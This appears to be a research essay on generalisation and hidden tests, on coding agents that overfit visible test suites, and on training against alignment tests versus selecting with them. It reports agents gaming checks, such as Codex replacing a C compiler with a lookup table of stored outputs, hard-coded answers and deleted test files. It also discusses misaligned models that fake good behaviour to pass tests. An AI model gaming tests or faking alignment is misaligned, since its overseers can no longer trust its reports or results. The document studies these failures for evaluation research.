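Skills learned in one environment don't always carry over to another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models trained in one environment scored about 3.4 points higher on average in others. But one 7-billion-parameter model's score on a simulated shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it was trained on BabyAI, a game of following instructions in a grid of rooms. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning greatly improved scores in the training environment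 but often lowered them elsewhere.

These losses qualify an earlier result in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Models trained with reinforcement learning could handle changed rules and unfamiliar images, while fine-tuned models tended to memorise. This does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will generalise from a narrow set of tasks.

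### Learners that expect an unseen test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes two history students. Alice tries to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob learns the chapter by heart. When they are asked in a multiple-choice exam how many elephants Hannibal had, Bob does better. The paper cites educational research which found that rote learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams and that essay questions discourage it.

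Withholding the exam questions from Bob was not enough to make him study like Alice. A learner who expects unseen questions has a reason to prepare for the kind of question that is likely to come up. That preparation leads to a general solution only if those questions require one.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can prepare in this way, because it can read in its instructions that hidden tests will check its program. The next section covers how models respond. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only while it is being tested, which is a particular problem for alignment tests.

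### When the test shares the training data's flaws

All three channels work only if the test is independent of the training data. Leakage removes the pressure to generalise, since a model that already has the answers gains nothing by learning the rule. Liao and colleagues report that 10% of the test images in the image benchmark CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set, and that removing them lowered accuracy by up to 14% in relative terms. A single item can also contain its own answer, as when a model has to predict whether someone has a bank account and the data includes their account number.

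A test with no leaks can still reward the wrong solution. In the notation used earlier for Goodhart's law, the training score is G + ξ₁ and the test score is G + ξ₂, where G is the ability the builder wants and each ξ is an error. If ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same flaw in the data, a model that exploits the flaw in training will also score higher on the test.

Suppose one classifier recognises 90% of cows wherever they stand. Another recognises 95% of cows on grass but only 10% of cows elsewhere. If 2% of the cows in the test are off the grass, the second classifier scores 93.3%, and a builder who trusts the test will choose it. The first would score higher only if more than 5.9% were off the grass.

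Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like the second classifier's a shortcut, because it fails only when the source of the items changes. In their small example, pictures showed stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons always in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes. A simple network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

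"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The argument about length doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut can be even shorter than the intended rule. For example, "look for grass" is simpler than any description of a cow. More data from the same source may not help either, and Geirhos and colleagues found that shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow.

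CoinRun also has a shortcut, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent that has learned to run right will also collect it on unseen levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin to random places, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the moved coin 59% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The agent didn't head for the coin, so the small difference may have come from avoiding hazards better. The unseen levels in Cobbe's experiment had shown that agents could cope with new obstacles and layouts, but couldn't show whether they were looking for the coin.

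Varied training solved the problem in this case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. This variation was enough to make "run to the end" fail during training.

### Equal scores and different models

In the cow example, the shortcut gave the higher score. Often the intended rule and the shortcut score about the same, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores.

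A held-out test can fail to separate two versions of a standard epidemic model that predict very different peaks. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so holding back some of the early days as a test wouldn't separate them. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, compared with under 5% in the second.

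Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

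Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual evaluation set. But on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

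Underspecification can be addressed without giving up ordinary accuracy, unlike a shortcut that raises the ordinary score. If the copies are tied on the usual test, a builder can add a test that separates them and choose the best. But this works only if the training process produces a good copy. If scores on the pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the expected best score among 50 copies is only about 25%. D'Amour and colleagues also found no clear correlation between scores on different kinds of corruption, so the copy that copes best with pixelation may be no better with poor contrast. Once a builder uses the extra test to choose a copy, that test becomes a validation set.

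### Splitting by group or time

If builders know which regularity is a likely shortcut, they can break it on purpose, as researchers did in CoinRun by moving the coin. If they don't know, they can hold out a whole group of cases instead of a random sample. A random split of the pneumonia scans puts the same hospitals in both the training and test sets, so recognising the hospital helps the classifier in both. If the test contains only hospitals missing from the training set, the classifier has not learned their pneumonia rates.

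D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. In a second experiment, 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure did about equally well on British patients. Their rankings on British and non-British patients had a correlation of only 0.135, so the British test was almost useless for choosing a version for non-British patients.

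Splitting by group also has drawbacks. The held-out camera contributed only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, and it was only one camera, so another might have given a different result. Holding out a group also can't expose a shortcut that exists in every group. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. If every clinic marks its patients this way, the classifier will still do well on images from a clinic it has never seen.

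Builders can also train on older cases and test on newer ones. This stops future information from leaking into training and is closer to how most systems are used, which is why it matters for malware filters. But the test covers only changes that have already happened, and the next change may be different. The newer cases may also be harder.

### Tests rebuilt against current models

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test of generalisation should have a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined right answer and items that most current models find difficult. To stay difficult, the test has to change as models improve. Dynamic benchmarks change by having people look for cases that the latest model gets wrong. Developers then train the next model on those cases.

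Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed an idealised version:

1. Builders fit a model to the current mix of items, with an error of at most ε on that mix.
2. Annotators find the cases that the model gets wrong.
3. The organiser adds those errors to the mix, giving equal weight to the original items and to each round's errors.

The final system takes a majority vote among all the models. Three rounds can greatly reduce the error. If the original items represent the whole distribution, the first model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all cases. Its errors make up half of the second mix, so the second model can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of those errors. The two models are then both wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. By the same reasoning, the limit is 3ε² for the first and third models, and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only if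 at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε², or 0.11% when ε is 1%.

More rounds may bring no further improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any weighting the organiser chooses, there are problems on which the vote's error can remain at ε²/8 or more. One reason is that later models can repeat errors that earlier rounds corrected. If the mix contains 100 equally weighted batches, a model can get one whole batch wrong and still have an error of only 1%.

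This is a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and a language dataset. They used only items that an existing model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error still levelled off above zero, and runs that started badly tended to stay bad. The simulations show that stalling isn't limited to contrived problems. They used small models, though, so the level at which progress stopped may not apply to current ones.

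Wrong labels make things worse, because annotators looking for a model's errors will also find errors in the labels. Suppose 5% of the items in a true-or-false test have random labels, and a model is wrong on 1% of all items because of its own mistakes. It will also disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all items. About 70% of the "errors" that annotators find will then come from items with random labels, and training the next model on those items won't improve it. The proof shows that such items can become a substantial share of the mix.

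A more complicated design can reduce the error to order ε³. The organiser runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier votes to the starting mix, and then takes a vote among the three results. This requires nine rounds of annotation in a fixed order, and Shirali and colleagues doubt that organisers could manage many more layers.

An organiser using a dynamic benchmark would therefore do well to plan for a few rounds, check the labels of the cases that models fail, and keep a separate random sample that nobody trains on. Items chosen because a model failed them can't show how often models fail in general, and without the random sample it would be hard to tell whether a new model fails easy cases that earlier models passed.

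## Visible and hidden tests for systems that write programs

Software is well suited to measuring how far a training proxy departs from what developers want, because anyone can run a finished program against as many tests as they like. Developers can let a system run one suite of visible tests while it writes the program and keep a second suite hidden until the end. They can then easily calculate the difference between the two scores, though explaining it is harder.

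### Patches that fit their tests

Researchers compared visible and hidden test suites before language models wrote much code. Automated repair tools take a program that fails some of its tests and search for a change, or patch, that makes it pass them all. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that most earlier studies had judged patches using the same tests that the tools had used to build them.

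One study of automated program repair used 998 buggy programs that students had written in an introductory programming course. Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a program generated most of the other by looking for inputs that exercised every branch of the instructor's solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, had access to the instructor's tests but not to the other suite. Each tool found a patch for almost 60% of the programs it tried.

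Every patch passed all the visible tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the hidden ones. If a program passed most of its visible tests before patching, the tools were as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them.

One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. When the researchers swapped the test suites so that the generated tests were visible, GenProg produced a patch that often returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first. That is correct for 2, 0, 1, the only one of the six visible tests where the second number is smaller than the first. For 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. It passed every visible test but only five of the seven hidden ones, one fewer than the buggy original.

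The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final programs often failed some of the generated tests. The difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant.

Later work found the same problem with other tools. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) reports that only 13.8% to 41.6% of the patches from four tools passed every test in an independent test suite. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites studies in which 73% to 98% of patches overfitted.

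More visible tests helped in some studies but not in others. Smith and colleagues found that patches built from a larger share of the visible suite did better on hidden tests, but the 2021 study found a very small effect in the opposite direction for suites that covered more of the code. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes an attempt to generate extra tests for 224 bugs, which changed the patches but was not effective at turning wrong ones into right ones.

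### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-suite design to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a whole system. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel, with about 110,000 lines.

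The agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests then combine those features, as real users would. If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests, the gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. In SQL, JOIN can match each employee with a department, GROUP BY can collect the employees of each department, and HAVING can keep only the groups that meet a condition. The visible tests check these commands separately, but a query to find the departments with more than ten employees may need all three.

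Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each command. In one such program, the grouping code couldn't find the department column, because the column came from the join and the two pieces of code shared no record of it. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, so Δ was 65 points.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were, on average, roughly 43 to 48 points lower than its visible scores. The weaker models they compared had nearly the same visible scores as the stronger ones but did worse on the hidden tests.

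Gaps also tended to be larger on longer tasks. The 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. (The abstract gives 28 and omits that the figure describes the worst runs.) Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and some short tasks had larger gaps than some long ones.

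Part of this trend may come from how the visible suites were built. Tasks under 10,000 lines had an average of 53 visible tests and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, although the longer tasks' reference solutions were nine times as long. The number of ways to combine features also grows much faster than the number of features. Going from 10 features to 40 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 780. An agent on a long task therefore had far less information about whether its program worked as a whole.

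### Longer searches and a compiler that looked up its answers

An outer program ran each agent repeatedly and decided which version of the code to develop next. More steps did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. In an earlier study of code optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents improved their visible score without improving the real one on 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100.

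The most extreme case came from a task to build a compiler for the language C. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. When given one of these programs, its submission produced code that only printed the stored output. The submission scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

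Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The outer program, AIDE, chose versions by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table. Choosing this way could have led to the same result even if Codex had produced the lookup table only once. If AIDE had compared the two versions on a few tests that Codex could not see, it would probably have kept the real compiler.

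### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, arguing that a genuine solution would pass both the visible and hidden tests. They work at Weco AI, and three of them helped develop AIDE, so they had little to gain from showing that it selected a lookup table. But the gap alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because an agent that tried to build an integrated system and failed would have a gap too.

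Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of the situations where it might be used, and the agent has fixed every fault that the visible tests exposed, so its visible score is 100%. If a hidden test uses four features in new situations and their faults are independent, the program passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The gap between the visible and hidden scores is then 19 points. For a weaker agent whose features work 90% of the time, the gap is 34 points. Neither agent games the tests, but the weaker one has a larger gap with the same visible score, as in SpecBench.

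Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. They say that the agent in the SQL example was not deliberately reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suites. The gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help when an agent could already combine features but had no reason to. This is hard to reconcile with calling every gap reward hacking.

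That label fits their case study of another C compiler even less well. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this compiler under human supervision, using a large public test suite called the GCC torture tests. Nobody had tuned it on SpecBench's visible tests, so it could not have overfitted to them, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. A compiler should reject these, but the torture tests contain only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues describe this as reward hacking of the torture tests, but it looks more like the result of a requirement that nobody had tested.

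The 83.3% may also overstate the compiler's performance, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite. If the compiler passed all 150, as it had during development, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) give more evidence in *OWE-Bench* that the gap between visible and hidden scores depends on how the two sets of cases differ. They tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks and could compare the two scores on 21 of them. The visible score was 18 points higher on average, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable. The gap averaged 10.6 points on the nine tasks where both sets of cases came from the same source, and 23.8 where the sets differed by design. On five of those nine tasks, it was at most 3.1 points. Much of the total was a distribution gap, in the sense used earlier for rebuilt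 photograph benchmarks.

Deliberate cheating was rare here too. Language models read the records of all 2,912 attempts, and people checked each suspected exploit. The reviewers confirmed deliberate efforts to exploit the scoring in only 38 attempts.

One model, Gemini 4 Argon, seems to have fitted the visible cases. The gap between its visible and hidden scores was 35 points, about twice the median for the other models. On two tasks that required rebuilding mechanical parts from drawings or scans, it ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. General weakness would not explain the first-place rankings. All the models faced the same cases, so comparing their gaps is a better way to look for overfitting than judging one gap by its size.

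Another approach is to change what the agent can see and keep everything else the same. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which agents had to build a software library. They built too little of it when they couldn't see the tests, but when they could, they passed by writing the required behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library was unused or missing. Unlike a difference between two scores, this result is evidence that the visible tests changed what the agents built.

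The reason a database fails two-thirds of realistic queries hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use it, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. Stricter checks for cheating would detect the lookup table but would not teach an agent to connect a join to a grouping. More training on large systems might help with that, but it would not stop AIDE from keeping whichever version had the highest visible score.

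### When agents expect unseen cases

The previous section suggested that a language model might prepare for hidden tests if it knew to expect them. SpecBench gave its agents some warning, because the specifications state that people will use each system in ways that combine its features, but this didn't close the gap.

In OWE-Bench, about half the attempts included a remark that the work might not generalise. When Cole and colleagues had the models forecast the scores from records of their own attempts, the average forecast gap between visible and hidden scores was only 5.5 points. The forecasts of the hidden score were 21 points too high, and were no more accurate for attempts that mentioned the risk.

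Cole and colleagues also gave some agents an extra hour on two tasks. They told some of these agents to check each change against the visible cases and keep the original unless the change did better. Agents given this instruction resubmitted their work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it, but their hidden scores were no better. When the extra hour made the hidden score worse, the visible score had stayed the same or risen nearly nine times out of ten, so checking the visible cases again would not have revealed the problem.

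*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the same limit in security work. Between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible functional and security tests failed the hidden ones. One program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but failed on addresses with disguised punctuation or many subdomains. In one set of 55 cases, every program passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so the model received no sign that anything needed revising, but five programs failed the hidden tests.

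Asking a model to look for its own reward hacking has had mixed results. In their earlier optimisation study, Zhao and colleagues sometimes showed the model its recent changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the test. When they did this each time the model set a new best visible score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

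### What hidden tests miss

A program can also pass the hidden tests without solving the problem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems and put most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. They held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also used language-model judges and software that detected changes to the test files, and people reviewed suspicious cases.

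In nine problems the tests rejected correct answers or contained cases that broke the stated rules. The table gives the results for the other 145, with percentages converted to counts and added up for Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A heuristic is a method that works on many inputs but not all, such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right.

| Result | Honest attempt | Heuristic | Hard-coded answers |
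|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 258 | 3 | 0 |
| Passed only the visible tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Failed a visible test | 132 | 25 | 2 |

(The table leaves out six correct Gemini solutions where the agent had changed or deleted a test file.)

Eight heuristic or hard-coded programs passed the visible tests, and five of them failed the hidden tests. Four genuine attempts also passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Classifying every program that passed only the visible tests as reward hacking would therefore have been wrong in four of nine cases.

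The three heuristics could pass every test because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones. A heuristic that gives the right answer on 95% of that collection has about a 60% chance of passing ten hidden tests, but a below 1% chance of passing 100. If the collection contains no input that breaks the heuristic, more tests from it won't expose it.

On these 145 problems, the agents hard-coded answers in 4 of 435 programs, and none of the four passed all the tests. On the nine flawed problems, they hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 programs, and three of those nine programs also passed the hidden tests. Sometimes hard-coding was almost the only way to pass, because the tests accepted just one of several correct answers. Bad visible tests can therefore encourage hard-coding, which hidden tests are supposed to catch.

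The language-model judges did better, and Gabor and colleagues found that adding hidden tests helped them little. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case. A judge can also recognise hard-coding in a program that fails the visible tests. But people checked only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged, so they could have overlooked a trick that every method missed. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite another study where judges did much worse on changes to large software projects.

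Detecting edits to the test files was the least useful method in this experiment. It flagged only the six Gemini programs, all of which were correct. Gemini usually deleted the file after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, add to text games an opportunity to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and record whether the agent uses it. This avoids the need for a judge, but it can detect only the kinds of cheating that the researchers planted opportunities for.

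### What makes a hidden suite informative

Hidden tests should not introduce requirements that the agent had no reason to expect. SpecBench's SQL queries satisfy this, because a database that supports joins and grouping should support both together. Its compiler suite is less clear-cut, because it includes 61 tests with invalid programs. These check something that a C compiler should do, but they don't combine features from the visible tests, so failing them isn't a sign that the agent built those features in isolation.

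Hidden tests can also depend on details that appear only in the visible tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares agents adding features to a program with and without access to the tests for earlier features. For the two models with usable results, access raised scores by 4 to 5 points. The tests legitimately helped agents notice when they broke something that already worked, but they also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. The specification should include any name that a test requires.

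Every SpecBench task has a reference solution that passes both test suites, which proves that passing is possible but not that the tests are fair. The original programmers' fixes passed the flawed SWE-bench tests described earlier, including some that required a function name nobody had mentioned. A second solution, written from the specification by someone who has seen neither the tests nor the first solution, would be more likely to expose an unfair test. It would also show how much a competent author's scores on the two suites differ when the author isn't trying to game the tests. SpecBench's formula implicitly assumes that this difference is zero.

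The hidden suite also has to be thorough enough to find the faults. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compares ways of generating tests for 41 recent programming-contest problems. The comparison uses programs that had all passed the official sample tests. Tests written by a coding agent reached 95.2% coverage, compared with 80.9% for the best existing method.

Small suites also make individual results unreliable. SpecBench's SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so a score of about 35% is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 65%. After the researchers added combined tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is equivalent to about three hidden tests.

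The gap is hard to interpret without the hidden score. The real C compiler in the AIDE run had a gap of 10 points and failed more than half the hidden tests. Some agents produced compilers that didn't work at all, and those had a gap of zero.

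## Training against an alignment test or keeping it for selection

A developer can use a test for bad behaviour in two ways. They can train on it, so that gradient descent adjusts the model until it passes. Or they can leave it out of training, run it on the finished model, and discard the model if it fails.

Whether to train against a test or keep it for selection matters most for alignment tests, which check for faults such as deception or obedience to harmful requests. An aligned model here means one that does what its developers intend whether or not anyone is checking. A misaligned model may still pass a test, so developers want to know how likely a model that passes is to be aligned.

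### Discarding the models that fail

Suppose developers have a list of training methods, and a model trained with a randomly chosen one has a 10% chance of being aligned. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. If the developers discard every model that fails and try again, they need about 5.6 runs per pass, and the model they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned.

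Now suppose they penalise failing the test during training, and the test is easy to fit, meaning a small change to the parameters is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Gradient descent will probably make that small change and leave the model misaligned. All 1,000 models then pass, but only 100 are aligned, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

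In a debate among alignment researchers that began in March 2025, one side argued that a misalignment detector is a poor training objective but a useful filter. Discarding a model that fails the detector's test can't train that model to pass. The remaining models passed for reasons unrelated to the test, so the test's original error rates still apply to them.

The benefit depends on the test and on the base rate. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. In the first example, requiring a pass on two equally good tests instead of one would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if the tests make independent mistakes, and it would take about 11 runs to get a model that passes both. If the same misaligned models fool both tests, the second adds nothing.

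### How training on the test could still win

The other side of the debate answered with Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × base odds

The base odds are the odds, before the test, that a model is aligned, and the posterior odds are the odds after it passes. The likelihood ratio is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. In the example, the base odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 90/10 = 9, and multiplying them gives posterior odds of 1 to 1.

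Training on the test can change both the likelihood ratio and the base odds. The argument for withholding the test assumes that training lowers the likelihood ratio to 1 and leaves the base odds unchanged. But training might also make more of the models aligned, as in the last two rows of this table of invented cases.

| Use of the test | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
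|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trained on, base rate unchanged | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trained on, base rate much higher | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Trained on, both change | 30% | 3 | 56% |

In the third row every model passes, so the test has become useless. The developers are still better off than if they had withheld it from training, and they need only one run.

Whether training ever raises the base rate this much is an empirical question. It might early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour. If the easiest way to pass at that stage is to behave well for the right reasons, and if those reasons persist as the model becomes more capable, early training on the test could help. Late in training, faking good behaviour may be easier than changing the model's motives. Even if a failing model is close to a passing one, training may not move it there, because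 gradient descent follows the whole training objective, and the rest of the objective may push harder in another direction than the penalty does.

The algebra is right, but the developers in the third row have no way to find out that the base rate is 60%. Developers who withhold the test can calculate the base rate, b, from the pass rate, which equals 0.1 + 0.8b. A pass rate of 18% implies a base rate of 10%, and a pass rate of 58% would imply 60%. After training on the test, all the models pass whether the base rate is 10% or 60%. To learn whether training on one test has helped, the developers need another that they have kept out of training.

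A test can be bad even if it is kept out of training. Suppose a test fails models that admit to many mistakes. An honest model with a few flaws might fail, while a deceptive model that admits nothing passes. Aligned models would then be less likely to pass than misaligned ones (a likelihood ratio below 1), so discarding the models that fail would leave ones that are less likely to be aligned than the first model trained.

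### Correlated runs, few retries and top scores

The 50% figure depends on each new run having an independent 10% chance of success. But training methods from the same research community are more likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the developers keep retrying until a model passes, they will end up with a passing model in either case, and the chance that it is aligned will still be 10%, so the retries will not have improved their odds.

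In a milder version, there is a one-in-five chance that half the methods work, and otherwise none do. The base rate is still 10%, but retrying until a run passes now gives an 18% chance of alignment. In both versions, a pass on the first run means a 50% chance of alignment. Failures are evidence that the methods are bad, so the developers should count them. In the extreme version, the chance of alignment is 10% after one failure followed by a pass, and about 1% after two failures followed by a pass.

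A company may also have the money or patience for only a few large training runs. In the next table, the runs are again independent, and the company releases its last model if none passes.

| Runs the company can afford | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that the released model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 23% |
| 5 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 86% | 43% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

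With only one run, the test can't improve the outcome if the company will release the model whatever the result. With three runs and a commitment to release one of the models, training on the test would be the better choice if it raised the base rate above 23%, well below 50%. But if the company is willing to release nothing after three failures, any model it does release has a 50% chance of being aligned.

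Developers also rarely stop at the first model that passes. If the test gives a score, they are tempted to keep the highest-scoring model, and whether that helps depends on the spread of scores. Suppose one model in ten is aligned, and aligned models average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, so that a pass mark of 73.6 passes 90% of them. If misaligned models average 67.2 with the same standard deviation, 10% of them pass. Raising the mark to 80 then increases the share of passing models that are aligned from 50% to 91%.

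But misaligned models might vary more, because some score well for reasons unrelated to alignment. With an average of 54.4 and a standard deviation of 15, 10% of them still pass at 73.6. Raising the mark to 90 now lowers the aligned share to 22%, and at 95 it is about 4%. (These examples assume bell curves.) Only about one run in 300 would score above 95, so this is a concern for a program that tries hundreds of variants but not for a company with three runs.

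### Reward models and too much optimisation

Researchers have measured the effect of choosing the top scorer from a large number of candidates, although the candidates were answers, not whole models. Developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The score is a proxy for human preference, and Goodhart's law suggests that pushing it too high will eventually do harm.

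*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the harm with a large reward model instead of human judges, who would have been expensive. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold model.

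They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model to write answers that the proxy scores highly. To put both on one scale, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the final distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is

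KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is zero at the start, and α and β are positive constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best results would come from choosing among about 150 answers, and choosing among more would give worse ones, though the proxy's score would keep going up. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. (It is unreliable very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

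Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons both improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. They also found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size.

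Normally distributed errors in the proxy would, alone, have made the gains smaller without reversing them. The fall after the peak therefore suggests that there were other errors too, and the proxy may have badly overrated some kinds of answer.

These results suggest that selection can cause trouble even without training. Best-of-n only selects, yet it overfitted the proxy. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same stage, but the two methods looked similar when the researchers compared them by proxy score, and reinforcement learning even reached a higher peak. However, best-of-n takes the top score out of as many as 60,000, while the developers in the Bayes example take the first pass out of about six. That difference matters at least as much as the one between selection and training.

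The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old, but later work has found related patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic fit. A correction to stop models from gaining by writing longer answers did not eliminate overoptimization.

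*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula for the performance that developers can achieve is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

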